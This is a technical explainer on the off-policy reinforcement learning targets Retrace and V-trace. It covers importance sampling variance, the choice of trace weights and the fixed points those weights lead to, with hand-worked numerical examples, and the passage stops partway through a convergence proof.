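# Retrace, V-trace and whose value they estimate: multi-step value targets from off-policy data

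## Value targets, old data and importance weights

Retrace and V-trace are reinforcement learning methods that estimate how much reward one decision rule would earn, using data collected with a different rule. Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016) introduced Retrace in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, and Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) introduced V-trace in *IMPALA*. Both methods correct temporal-difference learning, an older and simpler procedure that gives the wrong answer on such data.

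### Policies, returns and values

In reinforcement learning a program called the agent observes a state, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new state, over and over. Its policy is the rule for picking: π(a|x) is the probability of action a in state x. The discounted return from time t is

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward that follows the action at time t, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of one that arrives now.

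The value of a policy is its average return. Murphy (2025) gives the two standard versions in *Reinforcement Learning*. V^π(x) is the average return from state x when π picks every action. Q^π(x, a) is the average return from state x when the first action is a and π picks all the later ones. V is the average of Q over π's action probabilities. A learner needs both because it improves a policy by making an action more likely when its Q is higher than the state's V.

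A very small example is enough to check most of the claims about Retrace and V-trace by hand. There is one state, which repeats forever, and there are two actions: L pays 0 and R pays 1. The discount is 0.9. One policy, μ, picks L with probability 0.8 and R with probability 0.2. Another, π, has the probabilities the other way round. On average μ earns 0.2 per step, so

V^μ = 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.2 / 0.1 = 2.

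The same sum for π gives V^π = 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The action values under π are 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for L and 8.2 for R. Because this example has only one state, it leaves out the difficulty that two policies usually visit different states as well as choosing different actions.

### Value targets and fixed points

The plainest way to estimate V^π is to run π many times and average the returns (the Monte Carlo method). It is slow, because the learner must wait for the whole return, and noisy, because each return adds up many random rewards. Temporal-difference learning replaces the tail of the return with the learner's current estimate V of what the next state is worth, a move known as bootstrapping. After one step the value target, the number towards which the estimate moves, is r_t + γV(x_{t+1}). The TD error is the gap between this target and the present estimate:

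δ_t = r_t + γV(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t).

The learner multiplies δ_t by a small step size and adds the result to V(x_t). In the example, if the estimate is 0 and the agent takes R, the TD error is 1, so a step size of 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.1.

Nothing forces the learner to bootstrap after one step. The n-step return uses n real rewards and only then the estimate:

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1} r_{t+n−1} + γⁿ V(x_{t+n}).

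This quantity also equals V(x_t) plus the sum of the discounted TD errors, δ_t + γδ_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1}δ_{t+n−1}, because the intermediate value estimates cancel in pairs. Retrace and V-trace both start from this form and weight the TD errors.

If π chooses the actions in the example, the one-step target averages 0.8 + 0.9V. A learner that starts at 0 and moves all the way to the average target each time gets the estimates 0, 0.8, 1.52, 2.17 and so on, approaching 8. The expected update leaves 8 unchanged, since 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8, and a value function with this property is called a fixed point. Each update multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 0.9, from 8 to 7.2 to 6.48, and this factor is called the contraction rate. A ten-step target has a contraction rate of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so one update shrinks the distance as much as ten one-step updates. This faster convergence is the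 main attraction of multi-step targets.

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Using Smooth Convex Envelopes* (Chen, Maguluri and colleagues, 2020) analyzes updates that shrink the distance between any two value functions by at least a fixed factor below 1. Such an update has exactly one fixed point. Learners use random samples of the update rather than its average. The paper shows that with a constant step size, their estimates settle into a region around the fixed point, and that this region shrinks with the step size. Smaller steps and more data therefore reduce the noise but do not move the fixed point, so if it is wrong, the learner still converges to the wrong answer.

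### Why the data come from another policy

So far π has chosen the actions in the data, but often a different policy chooses them. The policy that chose the recorded actions is usually called the behaviour policy (μ), and the policy whose value the learner is estimating, normally its current policy, is called the target policy (π). The data are off-policy when the two differ.

Training data is sometimes old because the system is designed for speed. In the IMPALA system of Espeholt and colleagues, many actor programs each copy the learner's latest policy, run it for a fixed number of steps and send the results through a queue to a central learner. The learner does not wait for the actors, so its own policy may be several updates ahead by the time it uses a trajectory. The number of updates between the two policies is called policy lag. Accepting this lag allowed the system to process 250,000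 frames of experience per second.

Language-model training now has the same problem. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) treats some mismatch between the policy that generates text and the policy being trained as inevitable in practical systems. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) split the lag into a part that builds up while the model generates a response and a part that builds up between the end of generation and the response's use in training. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter model under different limits on the lag, looser limits slowed early learning, most markedly at the loosest limit of eight updates. The tolerable lag depends a good deal on the method, though. In *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) report stable training on data up to 30 policy versions old.

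Data can also be off-policy by design. Many learners keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and train on each piece several times. Murphy lists demonstrations from human experts as another source of off-policy data. Exploration also produces it, because an agent has to try actions that its target policy would rarely take, or it never finds out what they lead to. A single stream of experience can also teach a learner about many target policies at once, which was the main interest of Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*.

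A short test shows how ordinary temporal-difference learning goes wrong on off-policy data. We multiply the TD error by the method's weight and average over the actions of μ, the policy that produced the data. We then find the V that makes this average zero in every state and ask which policy has that value. Espeholt and colleagues characterise the fixed point of V-trace this way.

In the running example the next state is always the same state, so the TD error is r + 0.9V − V, or r − 0.1V. With no weight at all, its average under μ is

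0.8 × (0 − 0.1V) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.1V) = 0.2 − 0.1V,

which is zero at V = 2. The learner wanted the value of π, which is 8, and it has the value of μ. The test covers multi-step targets too. Those multiply each TD error by factors that depend only on earlier actions, and if the error averages zero in every state, multiplying it by something already settled leaves the average at zero.

### Importance sampling

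The classical repair is importance sampling, which *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) traces in off-policy reinforcement learning to Precup and colleagues. The learner multiplies each sample by the importance ratio

w_t = π(a_t|x_t) / μ(a_t|x_t),

which measures how much likelier the target policy was than the behaviour policy to take the recorded action. For L the ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and for R it is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The data contain R a quarter as often as π would have taken it, so each R counts four times. With this weight the average TD error becomes

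0.8 × 0.25 × (0 − 0.1V) + 0.2 × 4 × (1 − 0.1V) = 0.8 − 0.1V,

and the fixed point is 8, as it should be. The method has one requirement, which Chen and colleagues call the coverage assumption: μ must give some probability to every action that π might take. No weight can make up for an action that never appears in the data.

Over several steps the ratios multiply, because the probability of a sequence of actions is a product. The crudest estimator multiplies the whole return by the ratios of every action in the trajectory. Precup and colleagues observed that a reward cannot depend on actions that come after it, and their per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point. For a state value, the estimate from one trajectory is

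w_0 r_0 + γ w_0 w_1 r_1 + γ² w_0 w_1 w_2 r_2 + …

Dropping the later ratios does not change the average, because each has a mean of 1. In any state, the mean of w under μ is the sum of μ × (π/μ) over the actions, which equals the sum of π, or 1. An action value also needs no ratio for the first action, since Q takes that action as given.

The indexing is easy to get wrong. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) includes the ratio of the current action, as above, but the formula in Murphy omits it. In the running example, this error leaves every reward with its average under μ, 0.2, so the estimate is 2 instead of 8.

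### Why the product of ratios is unusable

The average of the per-decision estimator is right, but its spread is another matter. Under μ the average of the squared ratio, its second moment, is

0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 0.05 + 3.2 = 3.25.

Each further step multiplies the second moment of the product by 3.25, and discounting multiplies it by 0.9² = 0.81, so the discounted second moment grows by a factor of about 2.63 per step. After ten steps it is about 16,000. Over an unending trajectory the variance is infinite, a possibility that Munos and colleagues mention for importance sampling in general.

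The estimate is unreliable because some rare sequences have enormous weights. In ten steps μ typically picks R twice, and the product of ratios is then 1/4096. Sequences with eight or more Rs occur only about once in 12,800 tries, yet they contribute 68 percent of the product's average. A dataset of a few thousand trajectories will most likely contain none of them, so the estimate will be far too low until one appears and makes it far too high.

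Multi-step targets that use the full product of importance ratios can have high variance even when the value estimate is exact. Suppose the learner already has the correct value, V = 8, and forms a ten-step target from TD errors weighted by the full product. If π had gathered the data, the target would have a standard deviation of about 0.9. With data from μ, the standard deviation is about 40, so the learner needs some 2,100 times as many samples for the same precision. A one-step target on the same data has a standard deviation of only 0.4, but it gives up the faster contraction of multi-step targets.

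Precup and colleagues saw this in their experiments on 100 randomly built decision problems, each with 100 non-terminal states and up to 1,000 episodes of data. The target policy chose between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Per-decision importance sampling was relatively efficient in the long run when the behaviour policy chose evenly, but learned slowly when the behaviour policy reversed the target's probabilities, as in the running example. The second moment of the ratio is 1.36 in the even case and 3.25 in the reversed one.

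Theoretical results also indicate that the problem is general, with some qualifications. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) shows that the squared error of the per-decision estimator can grow as fast as 2^H, where H is the number of steps. It also shows that dividing by the sum of the weights, a common way to stabilize such estimates, does not remove the exponential dependence. Liu and colleagues show that per-decision weighting is not guaranteed to improve on the crude estimator. In one of their two-step examples, the crude estimator has a variance of 0.12 and the per-decision estimator 0.24, because the reward terms are positively correlated. They also find conditions under which the per-decision variance grows only with the square of the horizon.

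The variance depends heavily on how far apart the policies are. If μ stays as it is and π picks R between 1 and 39 percent of the time, the net factor in the running example is below 1 and the variance stays finite. With discounting, a little policy lag may therefore do no harm. Without discounting, even a small mismatch compounds over a long sequence. A second moment of 1.01 per token grows to about 21,000 over a response of 1,000 tokens. Li and colleagues describe M2PO, a recent method for language models that constrains this second moment directly.

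Retrace and V-trace cap the weights. With a cap of 1, an R counts once instead of four times, and a run of Rs can't make the product grow. But the ratio of 4 was needed to turn averages under μ into averages under π, and the capped weights no longer average 1, so it is no longer clear which policy's value the learner is estimating.

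## Computing an action-value target with Retrace

A one-step target for an action value needs no importance ratio. The target for Q(x_t, a_t) is

r_t + γ Σ_a π(a|x_{t+1}) Q(x_{t+1}, a),

and the target policy π enters only through the average over next actions, which the learner can work out from its own policy and its own estimates. Any policy may have chosen the recorded action a_t, which Q(x_t, a_t) takes as given. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) makes this point about soft actor-critic, a popular off-policy algorithm. Longer targets lose the property because they follow actions that the behaviour policy μ chose. That paper trains its multi-step critics on replayed data with no correction, deliberately, and accepts a bias that depends on the age of the data. Retrace keeps the average over next actions and weights the later TD errors so that the learner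 still converges to the value of π.

### The return operator

Write E_πQ(x, ·) for the average of Q(x, a) over π's action probabilities. The TD error for action values is then

δ_t = r_t + γ E_πQ(x_{t+1}, ·) − Q(x_t, a_t).

Munos and colleagues express several off-policy methods in one formula:

RQ(x, a) = Q(x, a) + E_μ[δ_0 + γ c_1 δ_1 + γ² c_1 c_2 δ_2 + …].

E_μ is the average over trajectories that start with action a in state x and then follow μ. The operator R turns one Q-function into another, whose value at each state-action pair is the average target for that pair. Each trace weight c_t is non-negative and depends on the action taken at time t. The product c_1 … c_t scales the TD error at time t in the target for (x, a). There is no c_0 because the first action needs no correction. If c_1 is zero, only the one-step target remains.

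The trace weight in Retrace is

c_t = λ min(1, π(a_t|x_t)/μ(a_t|x_t)),

the importance ratio truncated at 1, times a decay factor λ between 0 and 1 that the user sets.

The running example shows the arithmetic. Suppose μ took the actions R, L, R, the current estimate is Q = 4 for both actions, and λ = 1. The average of Q over π is also 4, so the TD error is 1 + 3.6 − 4 = 0.6 for an R and 0 + 3.6 − 4 = −0.4 for an L. The trace weight is 0.25 for L. For R the ratio is 4, which the cap reduces to 1. The target for the first pair is

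4 + 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.25 × (−0.4) + 0.81 × 0.25 × 1 × 0.6 = 4.6315.

The true value of R under π is 8.2, so this single target moves the estimate only a small part of the way.

Programs usually compute the targets for a whole sequence in one backward pass. If Δ_t is the total correction to Q(x_t, a_t), then

Δ_t = δ_t + γ c_{t+1} Δ_{t+1}.

In the example, Δ_2 = 0.6, Δ_1 = −0.4 + 0.9 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.14, and Δ_0 = 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.6315, which agrees with the sum above. The recursion uses the next action's weight, c_{t+1}, a shift that *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast GPU routines for such calculations, points out. Using c_t instead would give a target of 4.3615.

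The data contain no action for the last state of a recorded sequence, so the routines in *rl-triton* set the correction beyond the end to zero. The last TD error is still complete because it already includes the average value of the final state under π. That value is zero if the episode itself ended there.

### Four trace weights and their costs

Munos and colleagues compare four choices of trace weight. The table shows each choice with λ = 1 and the target it produces from the same three actions.

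| Method | Trace weight | Weight for L and R | Target for the first pair | Converges to Q^π | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | π/μ | 0.25 and 4 | 4.996 | for any π and μ | very high variance |
| Q^π(λ) | λ | 1 and 1 | 4.726 | if π and μ are close | can diverge |
| Tree-backup | λπ | 0.2 and 0.8 | 4.606 | for any π and μ | short traces even on-policy |
| Retrace | λ min(1, π/μ) | 0.25 and 1 | 4.632 | for any π and μ | traces never recover from a cut |

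With the full importance ratios and λ = 1, a single expected update gives Q^π exactly from any starting Q, but the variance of the product of ratios explodes. With Retrace's weights, the discounted second moment in the running example shrinks to about a fifth of its previous value at each step instead of growing.

Harutyunyan, Bellemare and colleagues (2016) proposed Q^π(λ) in *Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections*. It corrects the rewards instead of the probabilities, so it uses no ratios. The method adds E_πQ(x_t, ·) − Q(x_t, a_t) to each later reward r_t. This is the difference between Q's average over π's actions in that state and its value for the recorded action. When Q is accurate, the correction turns the reward earned under μ into the average reward π would have earned. Errors in Q make the correction wrong, and they can compound over a long trace.

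Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore need the two policies to be close. They measure the distance by ε, the largest value over all states of Σ_a |π(a|x) − μ(a|x)|, which lies between 0 and 2, and they prove convergence to Q^π when

λ < (1 − γ)/(γε).

In the running example ε is 1.2, so λ must be below 0.093, which is barely more than one-step learning. The condition tightens as the discount approaches 1. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, the policies may differ on only about half a percent of their probability in any state. The proof also bounds the contraction rate by γ(1 − λ + λε)/(1 − λγ), which is smaller than the one-step rate γ only if ε is smaller than 1 − γ.

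The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Q^π(λ) converges for every λ in the running example because the next state doesn't depend on the action. It can diverge if we change the example to have two states, where L stays in the current state and R moves to the other, and keep the same action probabilities. Suppose the estimates are too high for actions that lead to the first state and too low, by the same amount, for actions that lead to the second. With λ = 1, each expected update of Q^π(λ) multiplies this error by −2.35, so it grows without limit. Q^π(λ) diverges once λ exceeds about 0.43. Retrace with λ = 1 multiplies the same error by −0.54, so the error shrinks.

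Tree-backup, which Precup and colleagues introduced alongside per-decision importance sampling, weights each step by π(a|x) alone. It is safe for any two policies and can be computed without knowing μ. But it shortens traces even when the data come from π itself and need no correction. If π chooses evenly among ten actions, a TD error two steps ahead gets a weight of only 0.01 in the first pair's target, whereas Retrace would give it a weight of 1.

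The problem is worse when several agents act together, because the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' individual probabilities. If five agents each take their recorded action with probability 0.8, the joint action has probability 0.33, so the trace shrinks by two thirds at every step even with on-policy data.

Retrace never cuts traces more than Tree-backup does, since min(1, π/μ) is at least π whenever μ is a probability. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) shows that these larger weights also give Retrace a better contraction factor. The advantage vanishes if the target policy is greedy. Both weights are then 1 for the action with the highest Q and 0 for any other, so the methods coincide, as *TBQ(σ)* (2019) notes, and every trace ends at the first exploratory action. A target policy with some randomness keeps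 more of the data in use.

### Why the fixed point is Q^π

The proof in Munos and colleagues has two parts. The first shows that R leaves Q^π unchanged. If Q equals Q^π, then for every state and action, the reward plus the discounted average next value under π equals Q on average, so the expected TD error is zero. The weight on δ_t depends only on actions up to time t, which are already fixed, so the weighted average is also zero. This holds for any trace weights.

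The second part shows that repeated updates reach this fixed point, and here the size of the weights matters. Let D = Q − Q^π be the current error. The rewards cancel when one subtracts the target for Q^π from the target for Q. The remaining terms can be regrouped by pairing the average next value in each TD error with the Q-value that the following TD error subtracts:

RQ(x, a) − Q^π(x, a) = E_μ[Σ_{t≥1} γ^t c_1 … c_{t−1} (E_πD(x_t, ·) − c_t D(x_t, a_t))].

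Since μ chooses a_t, the average of the last bracket over that choice is

Σ_b (π(b|x_t) − μ(b|x_t) c_t(b)) D(x_t, b).

If every trace weight lies between 0 and π/μ, each old error in this sum has a coefficient that is zero or positive. The new error therefore can't exceed the largest old error times the sum of the coefficients.

That sum is easy to find. The coefficients at time t add up to 1 minus the average of c_t, and adding over all times gives

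1 − (1 − γ)C, where C = E_μ[1 + γc_1 + γ²c_1c_2 + …].

C measures how long the trace lasts, with later steps discounted. Its first term is 1, so C is at least 1 and the sum is at most γ. Each expected update therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, for any two policies. This contraction also means that there is only one fixed point.

In the running example, the average trace weight under μ is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so C is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.4), or about 1.56. The contraction rate is 0.844, compared with 0.860 for Tree-backup and 0.9 for the one-step target. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its initial size takes about 27 expected updates with Retrace and 44 with one-step learning. The gain is modest because μ and π differ so much. If they were the same, Retrace with λ = 1 would reach Q^π in a single expected update, while Tree-backup's contraction rate would be 0.742.

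Q^π(λ) violates the upper limit π/μ. With c = 1 in the running example, the coefficients are −0.6 for L and 0.6 for R, so errors of opposite sign in the two actions reinforce each other. The mistaken index in the backward recursion causes a similar problem. Q^π is still a fixed point, but the weight no longer depends on the correct action, and convergence to Q^π is no longer guaranteed.

These results concern average updates. The operator contracts even if μ never takes some of π's actions, but learning from samples still requires every state-action pair to keep appearing in the data.

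### Traces that cannot grow back

A sequence of L and then R has a full importance weight of 0.25 × 4 = 1, so it is as likely under π as under μ. Retrace gives it a weight of only 0.25, because it caps the ratio for R at 1. Daley, White and colleagues (2023), in *Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this drawback with a chain of states in which only one unbroken sequence of correct actions earns a reward. The behaviour policy picks between two actions at random, and the target policy is nearly greedy.

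Suppose that in a chain of ten states, the target policy favours the correct action with probability 0.9 in nine states and the wrong action with probability 0.9 in the tenth. When μ completes the chain, the full importance weight is about 40. Retrace's weight is 0.2, and each further mistake in the target policy multiplies it by another 0.2, so the learner gives little credit to the trajectory it should learn from.

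Capping the whole product at 1, instead of each ratio, is not a safe remedy because it can diverge, as Daley and colleagues show on an example problem. They extend the convergence proof to weights that depend on the entire trajectory, provided that each weight is at most the previous weight times the current ratio. Capping the whole product can violate this condition. Suppose μ takes R, R, L after the first pair. The full products are 4, 16 and 4, so the capped products are all 1, but the condition allows at most 1 × 0.25 after the L.

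Munos and colleagues had suggested a recursive version that meets the condition. It multiplies the previous capped trace by the current ratio and caps the result at 1. After L and R, this gives min(1, 0.25 × 4) = 1, so the trace returns to 1. α-Retrace, a later variant, lengthens traces by mixing some of the behaviour policy into the target policy, which changes which policy's value the learner estimates.

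### The next action must come from π

It is tempting to replace the average E_πQ(x_{t+1}, ·) with Q(x_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), the value of the next action in the data. The number is already at hand, and the truncated ratios seem to take care of the difference between the policies. They don't. The TD error is now

r_t + γQ(x_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) − Q(x_t, a_t),

and since μ chose a_{t+1}, its average is r_t + γE_μQ(x_{t+1}, ·) − Q(x_t, a_t). The Q-function that makes this zero everywhere is Q^μ. The weights on δ_t cover the actions up to a_t and leave a_{t+1} uncorrected, so no choice of trace weights changes the result. With Retrace's cap at 1, the expected update even converges reliably, to the wrong answer. In the running example the learner gets 1.8 for L and 2.8 for R, where the values under π are 7.2 and 8.2.

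The slip can go unnoticed. Both sets of values put R ahead of L by exactly 1, so a learner that only ranks actions would behave the same way with either set here, though the rankings can differ in problems with more states. The hand calculation with Q = 4 wouldn't reveal the slip either, because the recorded action's Q-value then equals the average of Q.

Fan and Xiao (2022) make this slip in a background appendix to *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, their paper on Atari-playing agents. They describe Retrace with the sampled form of the TD error and an average over trajectories from μ. They write that Q converges to the value of some policy but don't identify the policy, which for their equation is μ. An earlier version of the work, *GDI* (2021), has the same equation. The error in the appendix doesn't show that the agents' training code had it too.

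A target can use a sampled action correctly in two ways. The first is to draw a fresh next action from π instead of reading it from the data. Wang, Deng and Ren (2025) do this in *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* because the way their critic combines several agents' values makes the exact average hard to compute. With five agents and ten actions each, the average would have to cover 100,000 joint actions. The second is to keep the recorded action and multiply its Q-value by the full importance ratio. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* writes Retrace this way, with a truncated ratio in the trace and an untruncated one inside the TD error.

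Both have the right average, but the second can be much noisier. In the running example, with Q = 4 for both actions, the weighted next value is 1 after an L and 16 after an R, so it has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 6. The exact average has none of this noise, and neither does the fresh sample when the two Q-values are equal.

### Unknown behaviour policies and continuous actions

Retrace needs only one thing from μ at each step, the probability that it would choose the recorded action. The simplest solution is to store this probability when the agent acts. It must be computed under the policy that actually made the choice, including any exploration. In *Ensemble-MIX*, Danino and Shimkin (2025) train agents that alter their action probabilities to explore and sometimes act at random, and they record the final distribution after these changes.

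For data without stored probabilities, Munos and colleagues suggest estimating μ from the observed actions. Errors in this estimate are less harmful than in ordinary importance sampling, provided the target uses an exact average of the next Q-values under π or a fresh sample from π. Q^π is then a fixed point for any trace weights, so a wrong estimate of μ doesn't move it. If a ratio multiplies the next Q-value instead, an error in μ does shift the fixed point. Even with the exact average or fresh sample, if the estimate of μ's probability for an action is too low, the trace weight can exceed the true π/μ, and convergence is then no longer guaranteed. Tree-backup avoids this problem because it doesn't use μ, but its traces are shorter.

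When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, Retrace computes min(1, π/μ) from probability densities instead of probabilities. The evaluation proof still holds. Tree-backup does not extend to continuous actions, because a density is not a probability and can be larger than 1. The average over next actions becomes an integral, which a learner can estimate with samples from π, so Wang and colleagues' method of drawing a fresh action also suits the Gaussian policies they use for continuous control.

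Traces shorten quickly when actions have many dimensions. Suppose π and μ are Gaussian with the same spread, and their means differ by half a standard deviation in every dimension. The average trace weight under μ is 0.80 in one dimension but 0.26 in twenty, so a policy change that is small in each dimension can leave little more than one-step learning.

### Experiments and later use

Munos and colleagues tested Retrace in 2016 on 60 Atari games, using a variant of the deep Q-learning agent DQN. The multi-step methods replayed 16-step sequences from memory and used the current exploration policy as the target policy. Each score was the average of four runs. With λ = 1, Retrace had the best score on 30 games, Tree-backup on 15, one-step Q-learning on 12, and Q*(λ), the version of Q^π(λ) for learning an optimal policy, on 2. Retrace and Tree-backup tied on the remaining game, Freeway, which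 is why Tree-backup is listed as best on 16 games in an appendix.

The failure of Q*(λ) is the clearest result. In Breakout it scored 1.2 with λ = 1, against 299 for Retrace, and its average over all games fell sharply once λ rose above 0.5. The theory predicts this for a method that has no safeguard when the behaviour policy is far from the target policy.

The evidence that Retrace beats Tree-backup is weaker. In the published scores, Retrace is ahead on 38 games and Tree-backup on 21. If each game were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. The scores may also be noisy, since there were only four runs per game. With λ = 0 the three multi-step methods are the same algorithm, yet their average normalized scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.55, although that measure exaggerates small differences when the methods perform alike.

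Several well-known Atari agents used Retrace. *The Reactor* (2017) used it to train the critic of an actor-critic agent, which learns a policy and a value function together. *Never Give Up* (2020) and *Agent57* (2020) combined it with a function that compresses large values to make them easier for a neural network to represent. These agents kept changing their target policy as they learned. Munos and colleagues prove that Retrace converges with a changing target policy under further assumptions.

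*Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that methods that leave traces uncut have consistently outperformed those that cut them in large applications, even though the uncut methods have no general convergence guarantee. A plausible reason is that replayed data often come from policies close enough to the current one that the faster learning from long traces outweighs the loss of accuracy.

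Retrace is still used when the behaviour and target policies are further apart. Danino and Shimkin train teams of agents on tasks that include StarCraft battles, and steer them towards actions on which their critics disagree. This pulls the behaviour policy away from the target policy, so Danino and Shimkin replaced the Tree-backup target of an earlier method with Retrace and kept the average over π at the next state. The full method scored 0.96 on one StarCraft map and 0.94 on a harder one, compared with 0.79 and 0.77 for a version without Retrace. Wang and colleagues also found that Retrace did better than Tree-backup in every scenario where they compared the two, with three runs of each.

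## Computing a state-value target with V-trace

Retrace needs a critic that estimates Q, a value for every action in a given state. Many actor-critic learners estimate only V, one number per state, because they use the critic mainly to judge whether an action was better or worse than expected. Espeholt and colleagues give the example of A3C, an earlier method that trains many copies of an agent in parallel. For a language model, each token in the vocabulary is a possible action, so a critic for Q would need tens of thousands of outputs at every position in the text instead of one. V-trace is a multi-step off-policy target for learners that have only V.

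### Correcting the first action

Q(x, a) takes the first action as given, so Retrace does not correct for it. V(x) averages over the actions that π would choose, but μ chose the first action in the data, so V-trace needs an importance ratio for that action too.

Suppose a learner in the running example leaves the first action uncorrected but gives every later action its full importance ratio. Over an unending trajectory, its average target is the expected reward for one action from μ plus the discounted value of π, which is 0.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4 instead of 8. If it uses Retrace's truncated weights for the later actions, the estimate settles at 3.08, not far from μ's value of 2.

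The exact correction weights each TD error δ_t = r_t + γV(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t) by the product of the ratios w_0 w_1 … w_t, because the error depends on every action up to a_t. Murphy derives V-trace along these lines, starting from the on-policy n-step target and adding a ratio for each step. V-trace keeps the product but truncates its factors, with one cap for the last ratio and another for all the ratios before it.

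### The target and its two weights

For a trajectory of n steps, the V-trace target for the first state is

v_0 = V(x_0) + ρ_0 δ_0 + γ c_0 ρ_1 δ_1 + … + γ^{n−1} c_0 … c_{n−2} ρ_{n−1} δ_{n−1}.

The trace weight is c_t = min(c̄, w_t) and the TD-error weight is ρ_t = min(ρ̄, w_t). Espeholt and colleagues require ρ̄ to be at least c̄. Their δ_tV already includes ρ_t, so code that multiplies δ_tV by ρ_t applies the weight twice.

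The cap ρ̄ determines which policy's value the learner estimates. If ρ̄ is below the largest ratio, that policy generally lies somewhere between μ and π. Each term contains only one ρ, so large values of ρ do not compound over time, but the trace weights do multiply, and c̄ limits their product. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, sets both caps to 1 by default.

Truncating the last ratio changes the fixed point of V-trace but not that of Retrace. When Q equals Q^π, the expected TD error is zero for each action separately, so no choice of weights can disturb it. When V equals V^π, the errors for different actions only cancel in the right proportions. At V = 8 in the running example, the TD error is −0.8 for L and 0.2 for R. With π's probabilities these average to 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. With data from μ and a cap of 1, the average is

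0.8 × 0.25 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × 1 × 0.2 = −0.12,

so the estimate moves down from 8.

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) applies the two caps to action values in a method called Q-trace. As in Retrace, the product of trace weights starts one action later than in V-trace. The limit of Q-trace may not be the Q-function of any policy, whereas the limit of V-trace is always the value function of some policy.

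### A calculation by hand

A program can compute the targets for a whole trajectory in one backward pass. It sets v_n = V(x_n) for the last state and then applies

v_t = V(x_t) + ρ_t δ_t + γ c_t (v_{t+1} − V(x_{t+1})).

Suppose μ took the actions R, L, R, and V is 4 everywhere. The TD errors are 0.6, −0.4 and 0.6. With both caps at 1, the weights are 1 for R and 0.25 for L, so

v_2 = 4 + 0.6 = 4.6,

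v_1 = 4 + 0.25 × (−0.4) + 0.9 × 0.25 × (4.6 − 4) = 4.035,

v_0 = 4 + 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 × (4.035 − 4) = 4.6315.

The table gives the results for other settings.

| Setting | v_2 | v_1 | v_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ̄ = 1, c̄ = 1 | 4.6 | 4.035 | 4.6315 |
| ρ̄ = 4, c̄ = 1 | 6.4 | 4.44 | 6.796 |
| ρ̄ = 4, c̄ = 4 (no truncation) | 6.4 | 4.44 | 7.984 |
| No correction (all weights 1) | 4.6 | 4.14 | 4.726 |

Raising ρ̄ to 4 has a large effect because each R now counts four times. The targets also differ in length. v_0 uses three real rewards and v_2 uses only one, so states near the end of a trajectory get something close to one-step learning.

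The Retrace target for these three actions is also 4.6315, but only because of the numbers in this example. With both caps at 1, V-trace's weights are Retrace's weights times the truncated ratio of the first action, which is 1 for R. The TD errors are also equal, because V and both Q-values are 4. If the first action had been L, the Retrace target for that state-action pair would be 3.6315 and the V-trace target for the state would be 3.908. A test meant to distinguish the two methods should therefore start with L.

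The V-trace recursion uses the current action's weight, c_t, whereas Retrace uses the next action's, c_{t+1}. Using the wrong index does more harm in V-trace than in Retrace, where Q^π is still a fixed point. If c_{t+1} replaces c_t in V-trace, every term after the first includes the ratio of its last action twice and omits the ratio of its first action. In the running example with ρ̄ = 4 and c̄ = 1, the estimate then settles at about 8.77 instead of 8.

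### When the data are on-policy

If π and μ are the same and c̄ is at least 1, every ratio is 1 and neither cap has any effect. The target is then V(x_0) plus the sum of the discounted TD errors, which equals the ordinary n-step return. Espeholt and colleagues point out that Retrace does not reduce to this return on-policy. Even with λ = 1, it adds E_πQ(x_t, ·) − Q(x_t, a_t) to every reward after the first.

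Suppose π itself took R, L, R and the critic is exact, so that V is 8 and Q is 7.2 for L and 8.2 for R. The V-trace target is 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 8 = 7.642. All of Retrace's TD errors are zero, so its target for the first pair is the correct value, 8.2. Both methods are correct on average, but Retrace's extra terms remove the noise from the later actions. With an inaccurate Q, they would remove less of it and could even add some. For Espeholt and colleagues, V-trace's practical advantage is that the same algorithm works for on-policy and off-policy data, and is the familiar method when the data is on-policy.

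V-trace also has a variant with a decay factor λ between 0 and 1, in which c_t = λ min(c̄, w_t). With on-policy data and an unending trajectory, this gives TD(λ), a classical method that averages n-step returns of every length and gives longer ones less weight. The factor does not affect ρ, so it does not change the fixed point. EvoRL, another reinforcement learning library, has a λ setting that defaults to 1.

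### Why the expected update converges

Espeholt and colleagues prove that the expected V-trace update is a contraction. Let S be the average total weight that a target gives to its TD errors:

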